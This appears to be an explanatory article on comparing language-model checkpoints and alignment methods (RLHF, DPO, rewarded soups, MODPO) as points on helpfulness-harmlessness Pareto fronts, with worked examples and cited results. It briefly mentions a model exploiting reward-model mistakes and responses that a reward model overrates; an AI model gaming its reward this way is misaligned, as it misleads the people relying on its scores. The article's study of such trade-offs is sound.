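# Pareto fronts across reward attributes for comparing checkpoints and alignment methods

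## What does it mean to report a trained model as a point on a trade-off front?

A Pareto front is the set of best available compromises between conflicting goals. At any point on it, improving on one goal means doing worse on another. Researchers who train language models on human preferences use the idea because people want several things from a model, and these can conflict. For example, a model that answers every question fully will sometimes give a dangerous answer. The researchers score each model separately on attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than giving it one overall grade, and plot the scores as a point. They then look for the points that no other point beats on every attribute. They use these plots to compare training methods and to compare checkpoints (copies of a model's parameters saved during training).

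### How preferences train a model

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person, or sometimes another model, chose as better.

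The usual next step is to build a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

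A lead of 1 in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. The zero point of a reward model's scale is therefore arbitrary, and a score of zero on a plot's axis has no special meaning.

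In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model rates the language model's responses, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards responses with higher ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It measures how much each response's log-probability has changed since the start of training, and its loss falls as the preferred response's change increases relative to the rejected response's. This change acts as an implicit reward. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Trade-off fronts apply mostly to the part based on preferences, where there is no answer key.

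Both methods hold the model near its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved. The quantity that training maximises is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add that the penalty keeps the responses varied. The best solution to this problem has a known form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). With β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 148. A real training run gets only part of the way there, but the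 formula shows how much hangs on one setting. Two runs with the same data and the same reward model can finish in very different places because their developers chose different values of β.

### A model's coordinates

To place a model on a plot, researchers fix a set of prompts, let the model answer each one, and score every answer with an attribute model: a reward model, a classifier, or another language model acting as judge, which rates responses on one attribute. The average over the prompts is the model's coordinate on that attribute. A second attribute model, run over the same answers, gives the second coordinate. In symbols, with N prompts x₁ to x_N and the model's answers y₁ to y_N, the coordinate on attribute m is

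J_m = (1/N) × [r_m(x₁, y₁) + … + r_m(x_N, y_N)]

Every model on the plot has to answer the same prompts, partly because some prompts invite harmful answers more than others. It also matters because reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so nothing in their training makes the zero point on one prompt match the zero point on another. If all the models answer the same prompts, these offsets are the same for each model and cancel in the difference between two models' averages.

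Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use a typical set of axes in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and scored them for harmlessness and helpfulness with two reward models built on the much smaller GPT-2 large. For humor, they used a classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous, and took its raw output for the humorous class as the score. They acknowledge that each attribute is defined operationally by the model that scores it. A high helpfulness coordinate on their plots means that the helpfulness reward model gave high scores on average, which doesn't establish that people would call the answers helpful.

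Their examples also show how a model's answers change along a front. They trained a single model to follow priorities given in the prompt, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals such as deer, ducks, elk and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

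A point can represent any set of parameters that produces text, including a checkpoint saved before training ends. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) builds fronts by averaging the parameters of separately trained models. It also plots each training run as a line of checkpoints against two rewards, which shows whether a model gains or loses on one reward as it improves on the other.

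Averaging hides how a model's behavior varies across prompts. A model that refuses half of its prompts and answers the other half recklessly can have the same two averages as a model that is mildly cautious throughout. The coordinates are also estimates. A different sample of prompts or random seed would move the point a little, so a small gap between two points may be due to chance.

### Dominance, fronts and weights

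The table gives invented scores for five models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where higher is better on both. The last two columns hold weighted sums of the scores, first with equal weights and then with 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| M2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
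| M3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| M4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| M5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. M2 dominates M3 because it scores higher on both attributes. It also dominates M5, which has the same helpfulness score but a lower harmlessness score. Neither M3 nor M5 dominates the other, because each scores higher on one attribute. The same is true of any two of M1, M2 and M4. These three are the only models in the table that no other model dominates, so they form the empirical front, the set of non-dominated points among models that someone has trained and scored. The Pareto front proper is the set of non-dominated points among all attainable models.

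Usage varies a little between papers. Lee and colleagues call the undominated models the "Pareto set" and their scores the "Pareto front", while Rame and colleagues apply "front" to the models' parameters. Zhou and colleagues use "empirical front" for all the models a method produces, including any dominated ones. Below, both the Pareto front and the empirical front consist of scores, and the empirical front contains only undominated points.

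Dominance leaves M1, M2 and M4 unranked. Ranking them takes a preference vector, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one and set how much each attribute counts. Linear scalarization multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results into a single score. With equal weights, M2 comes first at 0.60. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, M4 comes first at 0.70. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, M1 leads until 0.4, M2 leads from there to about 0.57, and M4 leads after that. M3 and M5 never lead. A dominated model cannot have the highest weighted sum if every weight is above zero, so one can discard dominated models before anyone has agreed on the weights.

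The guarantee weakens at the ends of the range. With all the weight on helpfulness, M2 and M5 tie at 0.5, although M2 is plainly the better model. Lee and colleagues likewise note that a model trained with zero weight on an attribute may be able to improve on it without getting worse on the others.

Weighted sums can also miss models that are on the front. Suppose we add a sixth model, M6, at (0.6, 0.5). None of M1, M2 and M4 dominates it, so it joins the empirical front. But no preference vector ranks it first, because it needs a weight on helpfulness above 0.67 to beat M2 and below 0.5 to beat M4. M6 lies below the straight line from M2 to M4, and linear scalarization finds only the points where the front bulges outwards, known as the supported part of the front.

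In theory, mixing models can fill the dent. A system that tossed a coin for each prompt to choose between M2 and M4 would average (0.65, 0.5), which dominates M6. If such mixtures count as attainable models, every point on the front is supported, provided each point can be picked out by weights that are all above zero. Lee and colleagues call this assumption an idealization for any single network, since one set of parameters may not be able to reproduce the mixture.

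The weights also depend on the units of the axes. If every harmlessness score in the table is doubled, equal weights now favour M1, with a weighted sum of 1.00 against 0.95 for M2. The dominance relations stay the same, because stretching or shifting an axis doesn't change the order of the models along it. Reward models and classifiers have their own scales, so "equal weights" means little until the scores are on a common scale.

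### Why the true front is unknown

M2 is on the front only relative to the other models in the table. If a further training run produced a model at (0.6, 0.8), M2 would drop out, and no one could have predicted this from the existing scores. Other things being equal, more runs can only push an empirical front outwards or leave it unchanged, so it is a lower estimate of the achievable front.

How far the front could move depends on which training runs are allowed. Rame and colleagues observe that a better starting model, learning algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could each improve the scores, so for real applications the true front is unknown and has meaning only relative to a training procedure. They count a model as attainable if fine-tuning within one shared procedure can reach it, and they compare the fronts of two methods with everything else held constant. The KL penalty, weighted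 by β, is part of that procedure. A smaller β lets models move further from the starting point and reach scores that a larger β rules out, so Zhou and colleagues compare their fronts separately at different values of β.

A failed reproduction shows how much the training procedure can affect the front. Lee and colleagues re-implemented MO-ODPO, a method that puts the preference vector into the prompt and trains with DPO. Its inventors had reported a well-spread front. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B by updating only a small number of added parameters, the points for all the preference vectors stayed close together. Training for more epochs moved the points slightly forward but didn't spread them out. They attribute this to their setup, since the original work used a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning. A reader who saw only their plot might conclude that the method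 offers no trade-off.

### One number or several

Developers usually combine the attributes into one number before training begins. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical method, which is to train one reward model per attribute and take a weighted sum of the outputs. According to *SURF* (2026), this scalarization is practical when developers must balance helpfulness, faithfulness and harmlessness, because it lets them reuse an ordinary RLHF pipeline. However, somebody must pick the weights in advance. Rame and colleagues object that this leaves the choice to the engineers and makes it harder for anyone else to see. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a scalar reward hides important corner cases and that each new choice of weights requires retraining.

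The win rate has the same defect at the evaluation stage. It is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in some proportion, but the proportion cannot be read from the win rate. Suppose that M2 is last month's checkpoint and M4 is this month's. If the judge cares mostly about helpfulness, M4 will tend to win more than half the time, even though harmlessness has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3. A fall in an attribute from an earlier model to a later one is called a regression, and it is easy to see on a plot of the two attributes. For this reason, Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, warns that a single benchmark score can miss conflicts between objectives.

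A single number still has some merit, because a company that releases one model has to settle on one trade-off. A front only postpones that decision until the company can see the options. Paunova acknowledges that methods producing one model may be enough where preferences are fixed, and that attributes that rise and fall together may not need separate treatment.

Whether a front is worth the extra work depends first on whether fronts reveal regressions in practice that a win rate hides, or whether the M2 and M4 example is mostly hypothetical. It also depends on how accurate the attribute scores are. Every coordinate is the output of an attribute model, often the same one used to train the language model. If that model fails to detect some flaws, it could distort the front or reverse the order of the methods on it.

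## How does interpolating between model weights produce a front?

Weight interpolation trains one model per reward attribute, then averages the models' parameters in different proportions. Every average is a new model with its own point on the plot. The more direct method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate model for every preference vector, each on its own weighted sum of rewards, so it needs more computing time for every point added. For a front with two attributes, Lee and colleagues took 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train eleven models with MORLHF, and under 19 hours with weight interpolation.

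Here, "weights" means a network's parameters, not the weights in a preference vector. The proportions used to average those parameters are called coefficients, written λ.

### The recipe

Rame and colleagues named their version of the method rewarded soups, after model soups, an earlier technique that averages the weights of models trained on the same objective with different settings.

1. Start from one pretrained model that has already learned to follow instructions. Run reinforcement learning N times from that same starting point, changing only the reward. This produces N experts with parameters θ₁ to θ_N, one for each reward.
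2. Choose non-negative coefficients λ₁ to λ_N that sum to one, and compute the soup λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N. Do this for many sets of coefficients, run each soup on validation prompts, and keep the one that scores highest on whatever mix of rewards the user wants.
3. Answer users' prompts with that one soup.

The user's priorities affect only the second step, after training. Adapting to another user's priorities requires generating some text on the validation prompts but no further training. The soup is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running one expert. To draw a front, researchers plot the scores of all the soups instead of choosing one.

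### Two working hypotheses

It is a little surprising that this works. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be a useless one. Networks that developers train separately from scratch generally do fail in this way. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often don't: performance holds up all along the straight line between their parameters. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Earlier work had defined it for supervised learning and a single measure such as accuracy. Rame and colleagues extended it to several rewards, and it became their first working hypothesis:

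R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N), for every reward k and every choice of λ

R_k(θ) is the reward-k score of the model with parameters θ. The left side is the averaged model's score, and the right side is the average of the experts' scores.

Suppose one expert scores (3, 0) on two rewards and the other scores (0, 2). The midpoint soup, with λ = 0.5 for each, must score at least (1.5, 1.0). A soup at (1.9, 1.3) passes, but one at (1.2, 1.1) fails because its first score is below 1.5, and the extra 0.1 on the second reward does not make up for it. Like the invented model M6 earlier, the failing soup may still be on the empirical front, but no preference vector would rank it above both experts.

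Rame and colleagues mostly test this hypothesis by checking whether the curve of soups lies above the straight line between the experts. That check is slightly weaker than the hypothesis, because a midpoint soup at (1.2, 1.4) would lie above the line and still fall short of 1.5 on the first reward.

The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the soups cover the Pareto front, so that for every point on the front, some choice of λ produces a model with those scores. Testing this requires comparing the soups with every model that the same training procedure could have produced, not only with the experts. If training directly on the average of the two rewards gave a model at (2.2, 1.6), the soup at (1.9, 1.3) would satisfy the first hypothesis but refute the second. If the second hypothesis holds, some soup has the highest attainable weighted sum for any preference vector.

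### Why averaging can work when the models stay close

The theoretical case rests on a simplification. Near its peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down bowl, so Rame and colleagues assume that each expert sits at the peak of its own reward and that the reward falls with the square of the distance from it:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i sets how steeply reward i falls. This assumption is reasonable only if the experts stay close to one another, which is why their shared starting point matters.

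The midpoint between two experts is half as far from each peak as the opposite expert is, so on this assumption it loses only a quarter as much reward. The experts at (3, 0) and (0, 2) would therefore have a midpoint soup at (2.25, 1.5), above the required (1.5, 1.0), and the curve of soups would bulge outwards.

The second hypothesis follows too. Take a user with weights μ₁ to μ_N on the rewards. Setting the slope of the weighted sum to zero gives the best possible parameters:

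θ* = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + … + μ_Nη_Nθ_N) / (μ₁η₁ + … + μ_Nη_N)

This is an average of the experts, so some soup is optimal. Its coefficients are proportional to μ_iη_i, not μ_i alone. If a user weights two rewards equally but the first falls three times as steeply as the second, the coefficients should be 0.75 and 0.25, not the 0.5 and 0.5 that come from copying the preference vector into λ.

Real rewards do not fall equally steeply in every direction. Some parameters matter a lot for one reward and hardly at all for another, and each parameter would ideally have its own coefficient. A soup has one λ for the whole network. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards, using M, the largest ratio between the steepness of the two rewards along any one parameter. When each expert leads the other by the same margin Δ on its own reward, and the user puts weight μ on the second reward, the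 best soup falls short of the best possible weighted sum by at most

μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)²Δ / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M]

If M is 1, the loss is zero. For equal weights and a margin of 1, the loss is at most 0.03 when M is 2 and at most 0.17 when M is 10. The more the rewards disagree about which parameters matter, the weaker the guarantee.

Averaging the predictions of two networks is a standard way to improve accuracy. When the networks have similar parameters, averaging those parameters instead gives nearly the same outputs. In an image-captioning test, averaging the predictions did better, but it requires running both networks for every answer.

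None of this is a proof for real language models. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding without full theoretical guarantees, so they call their assumptions "working hypotheses" and test them experimentally.

### The 2023 experiments

For the language tasks, they used LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B, and trained small sets of added parameters with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Other tasks included captioning, image generation and a simulated walking robot. The table compares the results with those of MORLHF. Any number in it is a hypervolume, measured here as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

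| Task | Rewards | Soups compared with MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, faithfulness | somewhat worse: 0.367 against 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | completeness, faithfulness | about equal: 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | equal: 0.140 each |
| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | better |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | worse |
| Image generation | two aesthetic scores | better |
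| Image generation | two aesthetic scores and a safety detector | worse |
| Simulated walking | speed, speed minus a penalty on effort | slightly worse |

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR measure, in different ways, how far a caption overlaps with captions that people wrote.

On the two summarization tasks, interpolating between two trained models produced a front with much the same shape as the one from a whole series of training runs, and the difference on Reddit was under 1%. For a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the completeness expert's summary included the killings, the United Nations and the US embassy's no-go zones. As λ moved towards the faithfulness expert, the summaries mostly got shorter, which left fewer chances for error. The faithfulness expert's own summary was limited to vigilante violence causing panic and death.

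The other language results are weaker evidence. For answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant, both reward models in each pair judged whether a response was adequate, and they differed more in design and training than in what they were meant to measure. Soups between two experts trained for roughly the same goal ought to do well. For these tasks Rame and colleagues trained only one MORLHF model, on the average of the two rewards, so the plots show little more than that the soups pass near one competing point.

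In image generation, training an expert on the first aesthetic score also raised the second, but training one on the second left the first low. When Rame and colleagues moved the weights 10% or 20% of the way from the first expert to the second, the resulting soup beat the first expert on both scores, including the one that expert was trained on. They suspect that averaging also smooths out noise from individual training runs, which was the original reason for using model soups.

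MORLHF tended to win when the rewards conflicted. Fine-tuning for METEOR made captions worse on the other metrics, and the captioning pair on which soups lost included METEOR. The safety detector conflicted with the aesthetic scores because it flagged low-quality images less often. Rame and colleagues conclude that soups gain more when the rewards are similar and are likely to do worse when the rewards are fully opposed. They suggest this is because opposed rewards push the experts further apart in parameter space and increase the ratio M. For the walking robot, one MORLHF run with a penalty halfway between those of the two experts was slightly above the curve of soups.

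Another captioning result is direct evidence against the second hypothesis. When Rame and colleagues added a MORLHF model, trained on the average of BLEU1 and ROUGE, to the soup, the front improved, which could not have happened if the original soups had already covered the Pareto front. As a compromise, they suggest that developers who can do more training runs than there are rewards train a few MORLHF models at different preference vectors and interpolate between neighbours.

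The soups still gave good fronts after Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and captions, even though longer training could move the experts further apart.

### Soups of helpful and harmless experts

Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder test than two measures of summary quality, because a refusal usually increases harmlessness but reduces helpfulness. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) trained an expert for each attribute by DPO on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses labelled for both. The soups gave a smooth range of trade-offs, but each was less helpful than the helpfulness expert or less harmless than the harmlessness expert. A single model trained on pairs where one response was better on both attributes did only marginally better than the soups.

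Liu's own figures suggest a bigger problem. The table shows how the two experts and the best soup for Llama-1-7B scored on five sets of test prompts. Each cell gives a helpfulness score (higher is better), then a harm score (lower is better).

| Prompts | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.24 / −9.97 | 4.07 / −10.26 | 3.93 / −10.02 |
| Vicuna | 6.20 / −15.52 | 5.88 / −15.84 | 5.58 / −15.42 |
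| WizardLM | 4.56 / −11.03 | 3.51 / −11.50 | 3.62 / −10.96 |
| HH | 6.31 / −7.86 | 3.93 / −12.43 | 4.11 / −9.55 |
| AlpacaEval | 3.93 / −11.18 | 3.11 / −11.49 | 3.01 / −11.15 |

Under the first hypothesis, the soup does at least as well as a weighted average of the experts, so it never does worse than both. On Koala the soup is less helpful than either expert, and on WizardLM its harm score is worse than either's. On Vicuna and AlpacaEval it is worse than both experts on both attributes. On the HH prompts, from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the soup falls between the experts on each attribute, but it has only 8% of the helpfulness expert's lead and 37% of the harmlessness expert's lead. On a straight line between the experts, those shares would add up to 100%.

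Most of these shortfalls are small, and some may be noise because Liu reports no variation between runs, but the HH shortfall is not small. Other base models did better. With Mistral-7B, for example, the soup had a lower harm score than either expert on Koala and AlpacaEval. Still, the hypothesis does not hold for every pair of experts that share a starting point.

Liu's remedy, PEO, is to extrapolate beyond the experts. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the parameter changes that turned the starting model into each expert. PEO forms a soup and then, without further training, adds more of Δ₁ and Δ₂, in amounts chosen by trial on 1,000 development prompts. On the HH prompts, helpfulness for Llama-1-7B rose to 13.59, more than double the helpfulness expert's score, and the harm score fell to −12.67, slightly better than the harmlessness expert's. In Liu's example, a user asks for a company founder's home address.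 The helpfulness expert gave an address, the harmlessness expert refused, and the PEO model declined but offered the company's headquarters address instead.

Such large gains call for some caution. A quick search over a few numbers that more than doubles a reward model's score may have found much better responses, or it may have found responses that the reward model scores too highly. Liu calls the report work in progress.

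### Changing the experts or the coefficients

Rewarded soups trains each expert on a single reward, while Bone Soups, a 2025 method, trains each expert on a mixture that favors one reward. For example, one expert might train on 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness, and the other on the reverse. The larger share is a setting called β, which the method corrects for when it converts a user's preference vector into coefficients.

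Lee and colleagues compared Bone Soups with rewarded soups on BeaverTails prompts with β at 0.7. They measured hypervolume from a worst-case reference point, so higher is better. Bone Soups reached 9.48 against 8.79 for rewarded soups on harmlessness and helpfulness, and 6.98 against 5.54 on humor and helpfulness. The extra computing was negligible. The full Bone Soups method might do better, because they left out its extrapolation step. The released code tunes that step's settings on data that overlaps with the training set.

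They also report that its advantage on humor and helpfulness comes with sensitivity to β. This may be because β sets how far apart the experts' training mixtures are. At β = 1 each expert trains on a single reward, and the method becomes rewarded soups. At β = 0.5 both experts train on the same mixture, so there is nothing to interpolate between. Values just above 0.5 are also a problem if the coefficients have to combine the experts' training mixtures into the user's preference vector. With β = 0.7, a user who wants 90% harmlessness needs coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, which means extrapolating beyond the first expert. With β = 0.55, the coefficients are 4.5 and −3.5, far outside the range where anyone has reason to expect averaging to work.

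Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, keep the single-reward experts and change the coefficients instead. They object to using one fixed λ for every prompt and every layer of the network, because risky and innocent prompts offer different trade-offs and may need different values of λ. In their summarization test, setting λ equal to the preference vector, as many users of soups do, left up to 24.7% of the attainable score unused. Rame and colleagues had found the same shortcut close to optimal for captioning with BLEU1 and ROUGE. The two findings are compatible because, under the quadratic argument, the shortcut is correct only when the rewards fall equally steeply.

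Their method freezes the experts and adds a small gating network. At each layer, the gating network takes the model's internal state and computes how much each expert should contribute, so the mixture varies with the text and the layer. They train it with an evolutionary search that starts from 20 random gating networks (40 for three attributes). They score the networks on a fresh batch of prompts, discard the dominated ones, keep those that add most to the hypervolume, and create new candidates by recombining and randomly altering the ones they kept. Because the search compares scores attribute by attribute, it can also keep models in concave parts of the front, which a weighted sum would miss. The user's preference vector then determines which of the surviving gating networks is used.

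On a test of helpfulness against safety, their method produced a clearly wider front than rewarded soups, whose models stayed on one curve between the experts. A version with a single coefficient for all layers gave one of the two weakest fronts in their comparison of variants, with both LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. They ran their own method and rewarded soups with three random seeds, and the other methods once.

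On an assistant task with harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, MORLHF still covered more of the attribute space than this more flexible mixing. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the frozen experts, which limit what any mixture can reach.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

In plots of soups, the models tend to form a dense, even line from one expert to the other, but they would do so even if the method worked badly. A small change in the parameters changes the probability of each response only slightly, so the average scores change only slightly too. Interpolating between any two networks of the same design therefore gives an unbroken curve of scores, even if the networks are unrelated and their average produces nonsense. In that case, the curve would fall far below the straight line between the two networks' scores.

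A curve that bulges above the line is better evidence because it rules out a collapse in the middle, but it gives no information about models off the curve. Some models on the curve may not belong to the empirical front. For example, two soups made from the first image-generation expert dominated it.

The number of points on a front can also mislead. After two training runs, Rame and colleagues could evaluate eleven soups, at λ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, while each additional MORLHF point required another run. This difference partly explains why a plot may show a dense line of soups next to a sparse set of MORLHF points. Needing fewer runs is an advantage for a developer with a small budget, but it does not make any one soup better than a model trained for the same preference vector.

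Agreement with MORLHF is the usual evidence for the second hypothesis, but MORLHF training is imperfect, so a soup that matches MORLHF models may still fall well short of the front. Lee and colleagues used the same base model and PPO settings as for the soups to train MAESTRO, a model that follows priorities given in the prompt. It reached a hypervolume of 10.59 on harmlessness and helpfulness, against 8.79 for rewarded soups. If models that take their preferences from the prompt count as attainable, the soups in that experiment did not cover the Pareto front.

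## How do multi-objective DPO and other training methods produce a front?

Weight interpolation trains expert models first, then combines their weights to produce different trade-offs. Other methods include the trade-offs in training. Some train a separate model for each preference vector, and others train a single model that takes the preference vector as input along with the user's question.

### One run for each preference vector

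Researchers usually measure other methods against MORLHF, which needs a separate training run for each preference vector. Each run takes a lot of compute because the language model has to generate new responses throughout training. The reward models score every response, and a value function estimates how well an unfinished response will turn out. Zhou and colleagues describe this process as unstable and compute-intensive, and argue that conflicting rewards make it worse.

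The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of attributes. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 preference vectors for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four. In the BeaverTails experiment of Lee and colleagues, MORLHF runs averaged about 9.3 GPU hours each. At that rate, the 66 runs for three attributes would take more than 600 GPU hours.

### Deriving MODPO from DPO

Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) to arrive at the same models as MORLHF without any reinforcement learning. They begin with the known solution to the KL-penalised problem, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

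r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on preference pairs.

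With N attributes, the model should maximise a weighted sum of rewards, and the same relation holds for the sum:

w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO cannot use this directly because annotators compare responses on one attribute at a time, so there are no preference pairs for the weighted sum. MODPO gets round this by picking one attribute, k, that has preference data, and solving the equation for r_k:

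r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) × [β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − (sum of w_j r_j(x, y) over the other attributes j)]

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for attribute k makes Z(x) cancel again. For a pair in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/w_k) × D − (1/w_k) × M )

- σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.
- D is log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)], or how much more the preferred response's log-probability has risen than the rejected one's.
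- M is the sum of w_j × [r_j(x, y⁺) − r_j(x, y⁻)] over the other attributes, or the preferred response's weighted lead on them.

The term M/w_k, called the margin, comes from reward models that the developers train once or download, and reuse unchanged for every preference vector. If all the weight is on attribute k, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Zhou and colleagues implemented the method with only two more lines of code than DPO.

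The MODPO paper proves that the model that minimises the MODPO loss also maximises the KL-penalised weighted sum of rewards, so in theory MODPO and MORLHF reach the same front. The proof assumes perfect training and the true rewards. In practice, both methods rely on imperfect reward models, and the errors may affect the two methods differently.

MODPO needs preference pairs for at least one attribute. If none exist, Zhou and colleagues suggest labelling pairs at random. Random labels favour no response, so they act as a dummy attribute that does not affect the solution, and all the real attributes enter through the margin.

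### The loss for one pair of responses

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door. Response A gives full instructions for picking the lock, and response B recommends a locksmith. The annotators prefer A for helpfulness. Let β be 0.5, let helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and let D be 0.6 partway through training.

DPO on helpfulness alone multiplies D by β, which gives 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. In MODPO, if the harmlessness reward model scores A two points below B, M is 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The number inside σ is then 1 × 0.6 − 2 × (−1) = 2.6, and the loss is only 0.07. This hardly changes the model, so the annotators' choice of the riskier answer has little effect. If A were two points more harmless than B, the number would be −1.4 and the loss 1.62, and training would push the model strongly towards A.

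The result of training depends on the labels for many such pairs. Suppose annotators prefer the response like A 73% of the time, which corresponds to its helpfulness being higher by 1.

| | DPO on helpfulness alone | MODPO, A less harmless by 2 | MODPO, A more harmless by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside σ when D = 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.62 |
| Where training settles | A gains on B by a factor of 7.4 | B gains on A by a factor of 2.7 | A gains on B by a factor of 20 |

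In the middle column, the model learns to favour the locksmith answer even though every label it trains on concerns helpfulness.

The loss divides by w_k, so it can't be used when the weight on attribute k is zero. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues could use their harmlessness reward model for that end of the front, because it was a language model trained by DPO on the harmlessness pairs.

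### MODPO on safety and question answering

The safety experiments used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, whose prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with models trained at six preference vectors, from all the weight on harmlessness to all the weight on helpfulness. The experiments compared MODPO with MORLHF and several simpler methods, including DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. DPO soups interpolates between a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert, both trained by DPO. DPO loss weighting trains one model on both sets of preference pairs at once and multiplies each set's loss by its weight.

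The first version of the experiment used labels from two public reward models, one for each attribute, instead of human labels, and then scored the trained models with the same two reward models. This makes the scorers correct by construction, so the plot shows how well each method recovers a known target. It doesn't show whether people would agree with those reward models.

MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to learn with reinforcement learning because refusing to answer is enough. They also plotted each reward against KL divergence, since a slightly higher reward may not justify moving much further from the starting model. At β = 0.1 the two methods were equally efficient. At β = 0.5 MODPO had a larger lead in reward,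 but also a somewhat higher KL divergence.

MODPO also beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both settings. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of MODPO's lead over loss weighting to the difficulty of learning from two noisy datasets at once. The two methods also have different targets. Suppose one response leads another by 6 on harmlessness and trails it by 1 on helpfulness, and the attributes have equal weights. MODPO targets the weighted sum of the rewards, which puts the first response ahead by 2.5. Loss weighting targets the average of the two preference probabilities, 99.8% and 27%. That average is 63%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.55. Loss weighting therefore gives a very large lead on one attribute little more weight than a moderate one.

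The second version used real human labels for training and language models as judges. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's for harmlessness. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 judged helpfulness, because rating answers to such prompts for helpfulness violated GPT-4's content policy. Each axis of this plot therefore shows a win rate on one attribute. MODPO again had a better front than MORLHF, but no person judged the answers.

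In the question-answering experiments, LLaMA-7B answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains overall human preferences between answers, and annotators also marked parts of answers that were irrelevant, factually wrong or incomplete. Zhou and colleagues traced three fronts, pairing overall preference with each of relevance, factuality and completeness. MODPO consistently did better than MORLHF at a similar KL divergence.

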